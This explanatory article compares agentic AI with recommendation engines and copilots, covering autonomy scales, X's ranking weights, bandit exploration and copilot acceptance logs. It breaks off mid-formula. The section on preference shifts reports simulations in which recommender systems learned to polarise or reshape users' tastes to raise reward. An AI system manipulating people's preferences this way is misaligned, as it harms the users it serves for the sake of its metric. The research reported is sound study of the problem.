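# Agentic AI systems compared with recommendation engines and copilots: planning, acting, learning from results, and oversight

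## Three uses of a model: predicting, suggesting and acting

An agentic AI system is software in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to write, answer questions and send requests to other software. These systems are recent as commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 of them, of which 24 had appeared or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025.

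Most people already use two other kinds of product built on models. A recommendation engine scores many items, such as films, songs or flights, for one person, shows the highest-ranked ones first and records the person's response. A copilot drafts or suggests part of a person's work, such as a reply to an email or the next line of a program, and the person decides whether to use it.

Any of these products can contain a predictive model, which only turns data about a case into a score, a class or a forecast, such as the likelihood that a flight will leave late. The products differ in what happens to that output next.

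### One work trip, three systems

In an invented example, an employee in Manchester has to be at a client's office in Vienna by nine on a Tuesday morning and home by Wednesday night. Her employer allows 900 euros for flights and a hotel.

On a travel site with a recommendation engine, she types in the cities and the dates. The engine scores each of the site's 200 possible connections, roughly by estimating how likely she is to book it, and puts the ten with the highest scores at the top of the page. The site records her click and that she scrolled past the first four. She does everything else herself. She notices that the top flight lands after midnight, picks another and pays.

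She asks a copilot in her email program for a plan. The copilot reads the client's invitation and the travel policy, then writes an itinerary costing 840 euros in total, with a Monday afternoon flight, a hotel near the office and a Wednesday evening return. She swaps the hotel for one she knows and makes the bookings herself, since the copilot doesn't book anything.

An agent receives the same request, along with access to a booking system, her calendar and the company's card. It searches for flights, finds that the cheapest lands too late and searches again. Then it reserves a hotel, pays and enters the times in her calendar. Each search, reservation, payment and calendar entry is a tool call, a request by the model that other software executes. On Monday morning the airline cancels the flight. The agent reads the notice, books a seat on a later flight and tells the hotel to expect a late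 arrival, all without the traveller knowing.

Travel is a common example in writing about agentic AI. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, use it to distinguish generative AI, which can write an itinerary, from agentic AI, which can also book it and check it against other appointments. Stackpole's *Agentic AI, explained*, a primer from the MIT Sloan School of Management, adds that the agent can pay without human involvement if it has permission to use a credit card. Without the card and booking access, the same model would be a copilot, because it could only hand over a plan and wait.

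| | Recommendation engine | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes out? | A ranked list of flights | A draft itinerary | Bookings, payments, messages |
| Who makes it take effect? | Software displays the ranking; the traveller books | The traveller, by accepting the draft and booking | The agent, within its permissions |
| How many steps follow one instruction? | One round of scoring and display | Usually one draft, then a wait | As many as the task takes |
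| What can it change? | What the traveller sees | The text of the draft | Reservations, money, the calendar |
| What does it learn from? | Clicks and purchases by many travellers | Accepted and edited drafts, if the developer collects them | The result of each step; past trips only if it has memory or its developer retrains it |

Memory here means text or data that an agent stores and reads again on later steps or tasks.

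### A word without an agreed definition

The table describes clear cases, but people disagree about where exactly an agent begins. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace inconsistent uses of the word in computer science back to the 1970s and find that it still lacks a standard definition. They compare definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A script that buys the same train ticket every Monday arguably meets OpenAI's definition, since it accomplishes a task on somebody's behalf, but it does not meet Anthropic's because no LLM directs it.

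Other companies also disagree about what counts as an agent. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compares industry definitions on seven features and finds only autonomy in all of them. The definitions differ on memory, planning, learning, collaboration, perception and whether an agent needs a language model. They also differ on chatbots, which IBM and OpenAI exclude and the consultancy McKinsey seems to count as rudimentary agents.

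Regulators have not agreed on a definition of an agent either. Singapore's government published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that includes the statement, quoted by Raji and Bashir, that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent". *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, compares the definitions used by several European bodies. The European Commission and the British data protection regulator define agents broadly enough to include systems with no language model, so a robot vacuum cleaner that steers around furniture could qualify. The Spanish authority defines an agent as a system that uses language models to achieve objectives, which excludes the vacuum cleaner.

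Some of this looseness is harmless, but Bent had already argued in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) that it makes research results hard to reproduce and systems hard to evaluate, and that it would lead to bad policy. In the trip example, a buyer can't use a test of how well a chatbot answers questions about flights to judge how often an agent will pay for the wrong flight.

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compares existing definitions of AI agents. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the prevailing features are objectives, outputs (typically actions) and autonomy. All 18 sources reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, while only 4 mentioned data and input. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness come up often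 but not always. This comparison shows how people use the term, and common usage can be wrong about which features matter. Still, many accepted definitions leave out adaptation, so under them a system that never improves from one task to the next can be an agent.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes two terms that most people use interchangeably. An "AI agent" is a single system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, while "agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a longer time. A wider usage is more convenient for a comparison with copilots, because a single agent is enough to move from suggesting to acting. In this usage, an agentic system is one or more agents together with their tools, memory, permissions and surrounding software.

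### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line at all. They treat agency as something a system has more or less of, and they name four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
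- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the text, while a more agentic system takes the topic and searches by itself. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they do only what the factory intends and affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agentic.

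In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science, identified four properties and graded each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, and its grades follow those that engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. A program that recommends share trades has far less efficacy than one that executes them. Goal complexity increases with the number of subgoals the system has to order and balance. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which the system works well.

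The four grades together form a profile of a system. A single number would not be enough, because systems with the same grade in one area can differ in others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a 3 for autonomy to both AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. But AlphaGo gets 1 for both efficacy and generality, because it can change nothing except the position in a game, while the language model gets 3 for both. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, higher than the other two systems, but only 2 for generality, because all it does is drive.

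The efficacy scale fits the travel agent badly. It is based on three types of environment: simulated ones, mediated ones in which a system affects the outside world only through people, and physical ones in which it handles tangible objects. Software that charges a company card fits none of these, because the payment is real, no person carries it out, and the software handles no tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude with tools mainly in the mediated type but grant that it can act more directly through other programs. They present the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement. For software agents, whether anyone can undo the action and who bears the consequences probably matter more than whether the environment is physical.

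### Who does what: five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's remaining role, which makes degrees of autonomy easier to picture.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and asks the agent for help. In the Vienna case, the traveller would plan the trip and ask for fares as she went. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for her preferences, such as whether she would rather fly early or stay an extra night. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when a specified kind of risk needs her consent, such as a fare above the limit.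 At level 5 she is an observer, who can only watch the bookings appear. Risk managers have begun to use the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying the agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five levels and pairs higher autonomy with stricter controls.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Their example of a weak agent with high autonomy has only a calculator as a tool but runs in the background all day with nobody watching. This seems right, and it means that a company can buy a better model without accepting less control over what the model does.

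The OECD paper, as PPC Land reports it, has a coarser scale with four steps: the system only recommends, acts if a human approves, acts unless a human stops it, or acts with no human involvement. The five roles partly hide the difference between the middle two steps. If a traveller is in a meeting and doesn't respond, a system at the third step would make the booking, while one at the second would not.

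A single level also rarely fits a whole product. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's system for acting on websites, at levels 2 to 4, and it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. They rate Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, at levels 4 to 5 because it works on its own after the user sends a request. An agent could sensibly search for flights at level 5 and pay for them at level 4.

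### A working test, and what product names hide

Scales do not tell anyone what to put on a list. Staufer and colleagues were making a list, so they needed a test that a product either passes or fails, and they built one from the work of Chan, of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and of Feng. A system had to meet four conditions of agency:

- It operates at level 2 or above on the scale of user roles.
- It can reliably make at least three autonomous tool calls from a high-level description of the task, without step-by-step instructions.
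- It has write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as read them, and it can choose among its tools.
- It copes with underspecified instructions and adapts to new tasks.

A system also had to be important, meaning that it drew heavy public interest or that its developer was worth at least a billion dollars or belonged to one of several industry safety and transparency initiatives. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general purposes. Searches found 95 candidates, 30 of which were in the Index at the end of 2025.

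Requiring three tool calls sets a low threshold. The Vienna agent meets it before looking at a single hotel, and a third call doesn't make a system different in kind from one that makes two. Write access is the more useful condition. A system that runs forty searches and summarises the results has taken many steps, but without write access the worst it can produce is a bad summary.

A product's name is a poor guide to how much it does on its own. Microsoft Copilot Studio, one of the 30 agents in the Index, lets businesses build their own agents. While an employee sets up an agent, the software mostly assists, at level 1 or 2. Once the agent is set up, an event such as an incoming email can start it, and it may then do the whole job with no person involved. Yet Feng and colleagues cite Microsoft Copilot, a similarly named product from the same company, as a fitting example of level 1. GitHub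 Copilot, an assistant for programmers, is missing from the Index because Staufer and colleagues excluded it as a "narrow coding-only" agent, so its absence isn't evidence that it only makes suggestions.

The CSIS analysts see commercial motives for both overstating and understating what a product can do. A vendor can charge more for simple automation by calling it an "agent", or avoid scrutiny of a powerful tool-using system by calling it an "assistant". Buyers are better off ignoring the label and asking what the product can change without anyone's consent.

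### Agents and workflows

Much of what companies sell as agentic is closer to a workflow, a sequence of steps that a programmer fixes in advance, some of which may call a model. A travel workflow might find flights that land before ten in the evening, book the cheapest, and have a language model write a friendly confirmation. It uses AI and spends money without asking, but it isn't an agent, because the programmer chose the order of the steps. If the flight is cancelled, the workflow can't respond unless the programmer wrote a step for that. An agent chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. Anthropic's definition includes this distinction, but OpenAI's does not.

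The difference matters for oversight because a person can review a workflow for mistakes before it runs, whereas an agent's sequence of steps does not exist until the agent produces it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that systems that only execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight, while those that act independently may need more rigorous checks and monitoring. As a general rule, minimal oversight is too little for workflows, since one that contains a mistake will repeat it every time it runs. Many products combine workflows and agents. The 13 business platforms in the Index are typically workflow builders in which single steps contain agentic actions, so an agent may handle one step of an otherwise fixed sequence.

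### Where the usual contrast is too sharp

Recommendation engines make decisions, although they are often described as only giving advice. An engine can rank 200 flights on a traveller's screen without anyone approving the order, and she will probably never see the flight in place 140. Chan and colleagues list recommendations, along with health care and the courts, among the applications of automated decision-making, which is the use of algorithms to make decisions without human intervention. An engine's decisions are narrower than an agent's because the engine only determines what the traveller sees, and she still has to buy the ticket. But across millions of travellers, those rankings can affect more spending than any one agent with a company card.

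A recommendation engine also learns from results when it records clicks and adjusts its later rankings. Chan and colleagues cite research in which even simple predictive algorithms, depending on how developers train them, can learn to shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. An agent, meanwhile, may learn very little. Without memory, it can handle a traveller's cancelled flight well on Monday but, when she books her next trip, have no record of which airline cancelled.

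## How recommendation engines predict, rank and learn from clicks

The travel site's record of the Manchester employee's click affects what the site next shows her and other travellers. The engine uses such records to estimate how a person will respond to each item, and its developers later retrain the model on newer records.

The best documented large engine belongs to X, formerly Twitter. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), no other major social network has made parts of its recommendation algorithm open source. X first released code in 2023, updated it in 2025 and published a new system in stages during 2026. The versions differ a good deal, so a number from one may not apply to the next.

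### From the log to the page

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the engine loads her recent likes, replies and shares, and the accounts she follows. It then gathers candidates, the posts it might show her. The travel site could score all 200 of its connections, but scoring every post on a social network for every visit would take far too much computation, so a method that needs less has to select the candidates first.

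Some candidates are recent posts from accounts she follows. The engine finds the others by similarity, as X (2026) explains in the notes to its May release. One neural network turns her history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The engine multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code backwards from the finished feed to the parts that supply it. They report that candidate selection in the 2025 version produced about 1,700 posts per visit.

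Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked, and old posts, which in the 2025 code meant those over 48 hours old. The system scores only the posts that remain.

Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, estimates the probability of 15 responses to each remaining post. These include liking it, replying, sharing it, lingering on it, choosing "not interested" and blocking its author. The engine combines the 15 estimates into one score and adjusts it, for example by lowering the scores of further posts by the same author. In the 2025 code, the default settings twice multiplied a reply's score by 0.75 if the viewer didn't follow its author, which reduced it to 56 percent of its original value. Finally, the engine sorts the posts by score, takes the top ones, checks them again for spam and violence, and adds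 advertisements.

The engine logs her responses to the page and uses them in two ways. Her recent history is an input to the model, so a like this morning can change her feed this afternoon even though the model is the same. The engine's model is also retrained on the logged responses, which happens less often and changes the model for everyone. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional engines as learning offline, with periodic updates. Some newer engines use agents to ask questions and search in several steps, but Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) expect in *The Future is Agentic* that conventional pipelines may remain simpler and cheaper for stable, high-volume ranking.

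### How the weights decide the order

X computes the score as a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of a response × predicted probability of that response)

The symbol Σ means the engine adds up the results for all the responses it predicts. For example, a travel site might predict only two responses, a click and a booking. Flight A might get more clicks and flight B more bookings.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a booking | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with weights 1 and 2 |
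|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 |
| Flight B | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 + 0.50 = 0.62 | 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 |

Flight B ranks first if a booking counts ten times as much as a click, but flight A ranks first if it counts only twice as much. The order reverses at a booking weight of 4, where both flights score 0.32. Neither ranking is more accurate, because both use the same four predictions. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) describe the predicted responses as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each response is worth. The travel site can use better data to correct its forecasts, but not to determine how many clicks a booking is worth.

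X has changed the weights it uses to rank posts. Its 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The weights X published in August 2026 cut a reply to 5, equal to ten expected likes. The highest weight in The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) is 20, for copying a post's link to share it. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of likes a post already has.

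Negative responses can outweigh positive ones even when they are unlikely. Suppose a viewer has a 10 percent chance of liking a post, a 1 percent chance of replying to it and a 0.5 percent chance of sharing it by link. With the August weights, those responses add 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 to the post's score, for a total of 0.20. "Not interested" had a weight of −43.2 in August, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each code release. A 0.2 percent chance that the viewer chooses it subtracts 0.086, almost half the score.

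Mick is a single enthusiast and may have misread the code, but he reports that the weight had moved to −55.72 by the time of his thread, after at least three intermediate values since August. That would fit the pattern described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which noted after the 2023 release that platforms tend to adjust their ranking weights frequently. A one-time review of the weights may therefore be out of date within a few weeks.

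A weighted sum also lets a high rate of one response make up for the complete absence of another. Suppose the travel site lists flight C at nine euros and hides the extra charges until checkout. Travellers click on it 65 percent of the time and never book it. With a weight of 1 for clicks and 10 for bookings, it scores 0.65 and ranks above both real options.

Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility and argue that it helps misinformation on X. They rebuilt the 2023 engine, ran it on simulated users modelled on posts about the 2024 US election, and compared scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts linking to low-credibility websites, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post's score down until its predicted replies and quotations reached a threshold worked much better. On the travel site, the equivalent rule would demote any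 flight with almost no chance of a booking, including flight C. However, the evidence for the rule comes from simulation, and the rule depends on treating replies as a sign of thought, when many are written in anger.

### A log of what the engine chose to show

The site will never find out whether the traveller would have booked the flight in place 140. The whole log is limited in the same way, because it contains responses only to items the engine picked, in the positions it gave them. People also click more on whatever is at the top.

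The effects of early bad luck can therefore be permanent. Suppose 5 percent of the people who see a new flight would book it, which makes it as good as flight B. After ten people have seen it, there is a 60 percent chance that nobody has booked (0.95 to the tenth power). An engine that relies only on its log would estimate the flight's booking rate at zero, rank it last and collect no further evidence about it.

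The usual remedy is exploration, in which the engine sometimes shows an item to learn about it, even though another item has a higher estimate. Statisticians study this trade-off as the bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Trying an unfamiliar machine means giving up a turn on the best one found so far, but without trying the others, the gambler may never find a better one.

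The simplest bandit method reserves a small share of choices, perhaps one in twenty, for items picked at random. Another adds a bonus to each item's estimate, and the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. It is commonly proportional to √(ln N / n), where n is the number of times the engine has shown the item and N is the number of times it has shown anything. A flight with 10 showings gets a bonus ten times as large as a flight with 1,000. Thompson sampling draws a booking rate at random for each flight from the range that fits the evidence so far, then ranks the flights by these draws. A flight whose booking rate is uncertain sometimes gets a high draw and ranks near the top, while a flight that has been shown often but rarely booked almost never does. Contextual bandits do the same separately for different kinds of user, since a flight that suits business travelers may not suit families.

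Random choices also let analysts use the log to estimate the results of choices the engine didn't make. If the engine showed a flight to one traveller in ten, chosen at random, analysts can multiply its bookings by ten to estimate how many it would have had if every traveller had seen it.

X appears to do something similar for unknown authors. Mick reports that a new post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers can be tried out on strangers at around the sixteenth position in their feeds. The 2025 code also contained an option to add random noise to the ranking weights, although Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether X used it. This kind of exploration does little harm to the person looking at the page, since a poor flight in eighth place takes up a second of her time.

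### Predictions that change their own data

Exploration fills gaps in the log, but the engine's ranking still affects what people do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when using it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if an engine predicts that a flight will sell well and so moves it to the top of the page, that position helps it sell.

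In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once a model with those settings is in use. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller error on D(θ), so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when every model is measured on the data it would itself produce. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other, because retraining fits each new model only to data that the previous model produced.

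A recommendation engine's ranking can remain stable merely because of the order it started with. Suppose that two flights are equally attractive, and that travellers book whichever is on top 6 percent of the time and the one below it 2 percent of the time. If the engine starts with the morning flight on top, the log will show booking rates of 6 percent for the morning flight and 2 percent for the evening one, and retraining will keep that order. Starting with the evening flight on top would reverse the rates, and retraining would keep that order instead. The forecasts are correct in both cases, so an accuracy test would not reveal that the order was an accident. Real engines try to correct for position, but they must first estimate its effect.

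Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the function that measures error. Roughly, this means that people must not react too strongly to changes in the model. The two flights don't meet this condition, because a tiny change in the estimates can swap them and triple the bookings of one. In a simulation of loan applicants who altered their applications to suit a credit-scoring model, retraining converged when the applicants reacted weakly but not when they reacted strongly.

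### When changing people's preferences pays

Several researchers have asked when a training process would lead an engine to shift people's interests instead of predicting them better.

The period over which an engine measures its success can strongly affect what it recommends. Suppose an engine shows a traveller one hotel per visit. She clicks on 10 percent of the mid-range hotels she sees and 6 percent of the luxury ones, but after five visits showing luxury hotels, her taste would change and she would click on 16 percent of them. An engine that maximises the chance of a click on each visit will always pick mid-range hotels, and can expect 2 clicks over 20 visits. An engine that maximises total clicks over all 20 visits will start with luxury hotels, and can expect 0.3 clicks from the first five visits and 2.4 from the other fifteen, or 2.7 altogether. It changes her taste because doing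 so raises the total, although nobody programmed it to, and she ends up wanting hotels that her employer won't pay for.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a political news recommendation engine that used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts towards those that bring the most reward over time. The engine learned to polarise its simulated readers with early recommendations and then serve them material that suited their new views.

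Restricting an engine to immediate results may not stop it from changing its users' interests. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated an engine that learned only to predict the next click. An outer process trained several versions side by side and regularly replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. A version scored better, and so was copied, if its earlier recommendations had made its users easier to predict. The simulated users' interests changed more with this outer process than without it.

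*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that uses past data to estimate, before deployment, how a new engine would shift users' preferences. The method penalises the engine for shifts outside a range that its developers consider safe. In simulation, the penalised engines avoided manipulative strategies and still kept users engaged. Deciding which shifts count as safe is the hard part. People are often glad to discover new music and new cities through recommendations, so penalising every shift would discourage much of what makes an engine useful.

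In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how their simulated users' preferences changed. The results therefore show that ordinary training methods can find and exploit such a weakness if it exists, but not how easily real tastes change, or whether a real engine could detect the effect among everything else that changes a person's mind over a year.

X's published model predicts the next response to each post, which looks like the safer design. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that platforms also run randomised tests of ranking algorithms and look for the ones that keep users coming back. This resembles Krueger's outer process, with engineers doing the selecting. It seems likely to put some long-term pressure on users even when the model itself predicts only one step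 ahead, though these studies report no measurement of that pressure on a live platform.

### What researchers found in real feeds

Experiments with real users have mostly addressed two narrower matters: what engagement ranking selects, and whether a change in ranking changes how people feel.

Milli and colleagues studied the first in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the engine would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, so the researchers could compare the engine's choices with a chronological feed for the same person.

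The engine's posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Readers reported more of all four emotions the survey covered: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the engine's posts to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms want users to return.

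Participants did not prefer the political posts the engine selected. Milli and colleagues also assembled a third feed from posts that people said they wanted. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's existing opinions, so asking people what they want is not a complete solution either.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users about their personal values and compared their "For You" feeds with the feeds of accounts they had chosen to follow. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to people engaging more with material they disagree with, which the engine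 treats as interest. Li and Gao's proposed rule, which rewards predicted replies, could therefore also reward posts that people reply to in order to object. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the engagement ranking and the order of feeds that users had configured around their own values.

Surveys can mislead too, because people may describe how they would like to read rather than how they do. Still, a click is poor evidence of what someone wants if they would say a minute later that they would rather not have seen the post.

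*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, run without X's co-operation, that changed the ranking of posts to test whether ranking affects people's feelings. *Science* published the experiment in 2025, but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feeds and reordered the posts before they appeared. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four.

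After three days without any changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others for a week. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Anger and sadness also changed while participants were using the feed, but those effects were gone by the final survey.

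Two degrees is a small change, and both intervals come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States, which makes it sound larger, but they did not test whether it lasts for even a month. The result is convincing because the assignment was random, the effects went in opposite directions as expected, and 74 percent of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X.

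Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Piccardi and colleagues review, found no evidence that a chronological feed affected polarisation during the 2020 election. Those findings are compatible with the extension's results, because switching to chronological order changes the mix of all posts, hostile and harmless, while the extension cut exposure to one kind of post by 91 percent.

None of this confirms that real engines manipulate their users as the simulated ones did. In Piccardi's experiment, people chose the new ranking, and no engine learned to make users angrier to get more clicks later. The flagged posts did not get more engagement than other political posts, and removing them had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. The engine's reward for stirring up hostility with this kind of post therefore looks weak. But political posts got more engagement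 overall than other posts, so an engine could still spread hostile material as a by-product of favouring politics.

### What there is to inspect

Recommendation engines need oversight because of effects like these, which are tiny for one person on one day and appear only across many people. Having someone approve each ranking wouldn't work, because there are too many rankings and each would look like ten reasonable flights in a sensible order. It is more useful to examine what the engine is designed to optimize and its effects across all users.

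A recommendation engine's aims are in its weights, its filters and the measures engineers use to choose between versions. Published code may not fully reveal these. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in X's 2025 code where something essential was missing. The code contained 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of zero, because the real values were stored elsewhere. It also showed that a language model labelled posts as spam or low quality, but not how it did so. Some of the code was no longer in use, so an inspector who didn't check for this could have described abandoned mechanisms as current.

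X's August 2026 release included the weighting parameters, which closed one important gap. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the company still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would use the information to evade them. That is a fair reason to keep the systems from the public, but not from an inspector bound to confidentiality.

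Overseers could not learn a ranking system's effects on people even from its complete code, because those effects depend on how people respond. They need randomised comparisons between the current ranking and an alternative, with results broken down by group because averages can hide differences. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Epstein and colleagues found more provocative material in the feeds of Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. A platform can run such comparisons easily, while outsiders have to recruit hundreds of volunteers and build browser extensions.

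By sampling the output, an inspector can find problems that don't show up in the overall figures. For the travel site, she could collect a thousand result pages and check how often the cheapest flight that arrives in time is among the first ten, or how often flights like C are at the top. She wouldn't need the code, and she could repeat the check after every change of weights.

Some decisions deserve individual attention, mainly those that affect the people whose items the engine ranks. A small hotel that drops off the first page may lose most of its bookings, and a label on an account can reduce the reach of everything its owner writes. X has begun a pilot that lets some users look up the labels on their own accounts and posts. Readers have no equivalent way to find out which posts the engine left out of their feeds.

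## How copilots suggest and people decide

A copilot's draft has no effect until someone uses it, whereas a ranking takes effect as soon as the page loads. If the traveller's draft itinerary puts her on a flight that lands after midnight, the mistake does no harm unless she books that flight. How well this protects her depends on how carefully she reads the draft. Most research on how carefully people check a copilot's drafts has studied programmers and doctors.

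### From a pause in typing to a keystroke

The best-documented copilots are the ones that complete code. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how GitHub Copilot worked in August 2022. When a programmer paused, the software sent part of her current file to a language model as a prompt. The model returned a suggestion, which appeared in grey at her cursor. She could accept it with a keystroke, usually Tab, and if she kept typing, the software counted that as a rejection. It logged the time, the prompt, the suggestion and her response.

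An email copilot works in much the same way, except that it waits for the traveller to ask for a draft.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports on code suggestions at JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. Only 31 percent of requests to the model lead to a suggestion on the screen. Programmers accept 31 percent of the suggestions they see, so about one request in ten produces code that someone accepts. Some suggestions arrive too late, when they no longer fit what the programmer has typed.

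De Moor and colleagues tested two small predictive models that reduce this waste. One uses signals such as typing speed to decide whether to request a suggestion, and the other checks the finished suggestion to decide whether to show it. In live tests, the second model raised the acceptance rate by 33 to 48 percent, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from suggestions appeared to fall by 10 to 14 percent, though this could be due to chance. A copilot can therefore raise its acceptance rate just by showing fewer suggestions.

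The data collected while these models are running is biased in the same way as a recommendation engine's, because users can't respond to suggestions they don't see. JetBrains has to switch off the existing models to collect unbiased data for new ones.

The log is also a poor record of what people thought of the suggestions they did see. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded 55 students on a first-year programming course. The average student accepted 18 suggestions unchanged, accepted and immediately edited another 18, and ignored 36, with large differences between students. A log of tab presses alone would not distinguish the first two responses.

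Rejections are just as ambiguous. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as blind, since nobody can judge a line of code that fast. Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance from the code and the suggestion with 62 percent accuracy. Adding what the programmer was doing at that moment, such as thinking or reading documentation, raised accuracy to 84 percent. Acceptance seems to depend a good deal on whether the programmer was looking for a suggestion.

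A developer who trains a copilot to get its suggestions accepted therefore risks the same mistake as a travel site that ranks flights by clicks. Mozannar and colleagues found that using acceptance to choose between suggestions could favour fragments over complete pieces of code. Fragments may be easier to accept, but they leave the programmer with more code to write.

### What a suggestion is worth

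The expected gain from showing one suggestion, in seconds of the user's time, is:

gain = p·a·s − (1 − p)·b·L − r

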